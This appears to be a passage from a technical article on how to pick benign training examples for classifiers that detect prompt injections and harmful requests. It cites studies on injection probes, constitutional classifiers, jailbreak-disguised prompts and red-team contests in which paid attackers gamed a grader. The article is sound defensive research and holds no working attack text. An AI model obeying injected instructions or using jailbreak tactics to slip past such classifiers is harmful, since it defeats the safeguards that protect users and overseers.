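| Source of benign examples | What they share with the harmful examples | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same usage logs | Users, product and period | Harmful messages are rare, and the classes may differ in timing or length |
| Messages that a filter flagged and a reviewer cleared | Whatever made the filter suspicious | The sample reflects the filter's habits and contains few ordinary messages |
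| Harmless versions of harmful prompts | Wording or format, depending on the pair | Rewriting can leave traces, and ordinary messages are missing |
| The generator that wrote the harmful examples | The generator's style | Real messages may look different |

Usage logs come closest to a random sample of the study base, but using one source for both classes is not always enough. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied classifiers that check what an AI agent reads for injected instructions. Developers usually train these classifiers on simulated tasks that contain an attack. The harmful examples are moments when the agent has just read the injected text, and the benign examples are other moments in the same tasks.

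Both classes come from the same source, but they differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. A simple classifier given seven measures of position and length, but not the text itself, achieved an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had seen in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Developers who use logs should therefore choose benign examples from the same points in a conversation as the harmful ones.

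Messages that a filter flagged and a reviewer then judged harmless correspond to patients with an imitation disease, who reach the hospital with the same symptoms as the cases. Systems that screen in two stages produce many such messages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. The first stage sent about 5.5% of conversations to a second classifier, and the system flagged only 0.05% for refusal, so the second classifier cleared more than 99% of the conversations it received. People would still need to review a sample before using the cleared conversations as benign examples, because the second classifier may have missed some harmful ones.

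The harmful examples should also have passed through the first filter. If that filter rarely flags harmful emails, few of the harmful examples will be emails, and developers will have to look for harmful emails among unflagged messages.

### Pairs that differ only in the harm

In a well-made pair, the harmless prompt shares some feature with the harmful one. The XSTest question about how to kill a Python process keeps an alarming word but changes its meaning. The shared feature can also be a disguise. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which produced the WildJailbreak dataset, used selected jailbreak tactics to rewrite plain harmful requests to ask for the same information less openly. If developers disguise harmless requests with the same tactics, the disguise no longer indicates whether a request is harmful.

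Harmless prompts from a jailbreak dataset are not necessarily difficult, as Nikolenko and colleagues found with WildJailbreak. Developers therefore need to check which features the harmful and harmless prompts in their pairs share.

Kale and Vishwanath made two kinds of benign counterpart for each attack that used a particular format. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" contains a harmless notice in the attack's format. They added both to the training data, along with other moments from attack-free tasks and some attacks without that format, then trained the same type of classifier as before. The table gives medians for six language models.

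| | Seen applications, original data | Seen applications, pairs added | New applications, original data | New applications, pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks caught | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, false alarms fell sharply and the classifier caught almost as many plain-text attacks as before. In new applications, it missed 42% of plain-text attacks instead of 11%, partly because all its scores were lower there and fewer attacks reached the threshold. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal traffic in the training applications, it caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, up from 69% with the original data. But the results varied by language model, and for some models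 the pairs did not improve detection.

Each kind of pair mainly corrects the difference it was made to remove. In a separate comparison in familiar applications, adding only clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, but the classifier still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes reduced the share of look-alikes flagged from 96% to 12%, but the classifier still flagged 37% of twins. The third row of the main table covers a type of harmless instruction that was not in the training data, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. False alarms on these instructions also fell, but the classifier still flagged a third of them in familiar applications.

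Pairs can also leave an artifact in place. In the simulated banking application, every attack that involved a transfer used the same attacker's account number, which was missing from the clean twins. A classifier could have learned to recognise that number. However, the classifier still ranked attacks above their twins in new applications that shared none of these account details, with an AUC of 0.92, so recognising the number cannot explain all of its success.

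### Both classes from one generator

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write both the harmful and the benign examples. They gave it a "constitution", a list of topics that the classifier should block or allow, and had the model write queries and answers on each. They then varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding jailbreak techniques.

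One of these classifiers was meant to block only information about chemical weapons. Its list of "harmless" topics included ordinary chemistry, everyday subjects, and harmful subjects outside its task, such as making a fake ID. Some topics on this list repeated wording from the harmful list, such as "developing release systems for a computer program", which resembled a harmful topic about developing release systems for a weapon.

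Sharma and colleagues also trained a version without the generated harmless examples. Its benign examples came from a separate pool of text, a different source from its harmful ones. Restoring the generated harmless examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. This is fairly direct evidence for collecting both classes in the same way, but the restored examples also covered more topics, including some close to the forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues attribute the improvement to a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless content. The experiment cannot separate that effect from the benefit of a shared style.

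Removing any one of the three groups of harmless topics made the classifiers worse, even when the group had nothing to do with chemistry or harm, so examples far from the boundary were useful too.

The full training set still had a one-sided source, because the separate pool from contractors contained only benign text. A classifier could learn to treat the contractors' style as a sign of safety. Mixing in varied harmful examples should weaken this shortcut, but Sharma and colleagues do not report testing whether it does.

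Cunningham and colleagues also used generated training data for the newer system. It flagged 0.05% of real conversations during a month in which it scored them without blocking any. Sharma and colleagues had reported a 0.38% increase in refusals, but from a different test. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with newer thresholds and a broader list of forbidden topics, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The new design therefore accounts for much less of the drop than a direct comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% would suggest.

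People paid to attack the rebuilt older system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, and they found one such weakness in the new system in 198,000 attempts. The new system's rate is lower, but with only one weakness found, the difference could be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more like production traffic could improve the classifiers further.

### Why difficult benign examples are not enough

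Replacing benign training examples that are too easy with only difficult ones produces the opposite error, because messages near the boundary are not a fair sample of the study base either.

Suppose the word "kill" appears in 20% of harmful messages and 1% of benign ones. An old filter flags half of the benign messages with the word and 0.5% of those without it. The table shows what a new classifier would learn from different samples of 100,000 benign messages, if its harmful examples were a fair sample.

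| Benign examples used | With "kill" | Without "kill" | Odds ratio for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 25 |
| Only the flagged messages | 500 | 495 | 0.25 |
| Flagged messages and a tenth of the others | 550 | 10,345 | 4.7 |
| The same, with each unflagged message counted ten times | 1,000 | 99,000 | 25 |

A classifier trained only on the flagged messages would learn that "kill" is a sign of safety. Adding ordinary messages makes the word a sign of harm, and weighting the messages to account for how heavily the developers sampled them recovers the correct strength of that association. The weighting works because every benign message had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

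A test set made only of difficult examples is misleading too. The table shows how often Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons classifiers wrongly blocked different kinds of harmless material. The figures for conversations exclude the language model's own refusals.

| Harmless material | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 1.5% |
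| Users' chatbot conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a difficult science test | 26.05% |

The highest rate is almost 70 times the lowest. If one message in 1,000 were as technical as the GPQA questions, those messages would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate. At a chemical company where such messages made up 20% of the total, they would add 5.2 points. Developers need both rates and an estimate of how common each kind of message is in their product.

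Kramár and colleagues calculated one false-alarm rate for material unrelated to cyberattacks, including real user traffic, and separate rates for difficult harmless prompts. When choosing a threshold, they gave the greatest weight to false alarms on the unrelated material. A defender asking how an attack works may write much the same message as an attacker, so a low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence about how often the classifier wrongly flags security staff.

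Labels are also less reliable near the boundary. Sharma and colleagues left out the "benign" examples that their automated attack generator produced, because these were too close to the forbidden topics and made the training data noisy. If reviewers often disagree about an example, adding more like it may teach the classifier the reviewers' mistakes.

### When harmful messages are too rare to find

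Some harms rarely appear in usage logs. If one message in 100,000 asked for help with a chemical weapon, developers would have to review about ten million messages to find 100 examples. Reviewing only the messages that an existing filter flags takes less work, but reviewers then can't see what the filter misses. If they check 3,000 random unflagged messages and find no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), so ten million unflagged messages could include 10,000 harmful ones.

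False alarms are easier to measure because nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share of messages flagged is close to the false-alarm rate. Even if every conversation the newer Anthropic system flagged was harmless, it would have wrongly flagged only 0.05% of traffic.

Developers can obtain harmful examples by inserting attacks into normal tasks and keeping a clean copy of each, as Kale and Vishwanath did. They can also pay people to attack the product through its normal interface. The same people should then write harmless requests using the same techniques, so that their style and methods appear in both classes.

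Paid attackers may behave differently from real ones. In the contest run by Sharma and colleagues, an automated grader paid out when an answer contained enough of the expected details. Many of the most successful entries exploited the grader, for instance by making the model write very long answers. A classifier trained on such entries could learn that length is a sign of harm. Developers can at least test the classifier on messages from people they left out of the training data, as Cunningham and colleagues did with about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks. This shows whether the classifier recognises more than particular people's habits, but it does not provide a sample of real attackers.

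### Seven attempts at repair

Developers often inherit a collection whose harmful and benign examples come from different sources. Fomin tried seven ways of making a classifier less dependent on its sources, six with Llama and one with Gemma. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on datasets left out of training.

| Repair | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +0.4 |
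| Removing directions that identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by 1/dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by 1/√dataset size | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and benign examples within datasets | 0.0 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to eliminating the gap between ordinary tests and tests on new datasets. The averages also leave out large gains on some datasets and large losses on others. Adversarial training, in which one part of the system is trained to identify the dataset and the rest is trained to make this difficult, raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9. Fomin found no settings that both improved the average and gave stable results.

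The second repair removed the 16 combinations of activations that were most useful for identifying which dataset an example came from. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random combinations changed average accuracy by only about 0.02 points, so the repair must have removed some information that the classifier needed to recognise attacks.

Datasets with only one label make this kind of damage likely. If each dataset in a collection had only one label, a classifier whose features carried no information about the dataset would also have none about harm. In Fomin's collection, though, the gap also appeared in datasets with more than one label.

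Fomin tried a reasonable but not exhaustive range of settings. In the experiments, these standard repairs did little for this collection, but a better method might work.

### Why weighting cannot supply missing examples

Weighting can work if every source contains both classes. Suppose the earlier invented training set had 1,000 examples of each class, with emails making up 800 of the benign ones but only 20 of the harmful ones. Developers could count each harmful email ten times and each benign email as a quarter of an example, then weight the plain-text messages so that each class still totals 1,000. Emails would then make up 20% of each class, and email formatting would no longer predict the label. The classifier would still have only 20 harmful emails to learn from, so any peculiarity of those 20 would have a large effect.

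Weighting could not help if the training data had no harmful emails, because there would be none to give more weight. The data would fit equally well with these emails being benign because of what they say and with all emails being benign. Only a harmful email could distinguish the two explanations. The heart drug study would have had the same problem if none of its controls had heart disease.

Most of Fomin's weighting schemes did not address this problem. Weighting by dataset size changes how much the Enron emails count in the total, but they are all still benign. Balancing the classes within each dataset has no effect on a dataset with only one class.

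### What to drop and what to collect

Dropping a source is reasonable if the classifier will never screen inputs like those in it. For example, the Enron archive is of little use in training a classifier for a chatbot that does not read emails. But developers should also remove collections of email attacks, so that the remaining emails are not mostly attacks.

If the classifier must recognise the attacks in a one-sided source, collecting benign examples to match them is a better use of labelling effort. For Mosscap, developers could give a chatbot the password instruction that all the attacks share, have people ask it ordinary questions, and label those conversations benign. A thousand of them would give the classifier harmless examples that contain the instruction, which another thousand Enron emails would not.

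Developers could instead delete the instruction from every Mosscap example. This takes almost no work and removes an obvious artifact, but the examples may still share a style that nobody has noticed. It also leaves the classifier untrained on an instruction that might appear in use.

Kale and Vishwanath's results support collecting close matches. In familiar applications, adding clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%. Adding benign moments from attack-free tasks that did not match an attack's position reduced it only to 45%. Developers can first add a few hundred matched examples, retrain the classifier, and test it on a source they left out. If false alarms fall and the classifier still catches the attacks, labelling more matched examples is probably worthwhile.
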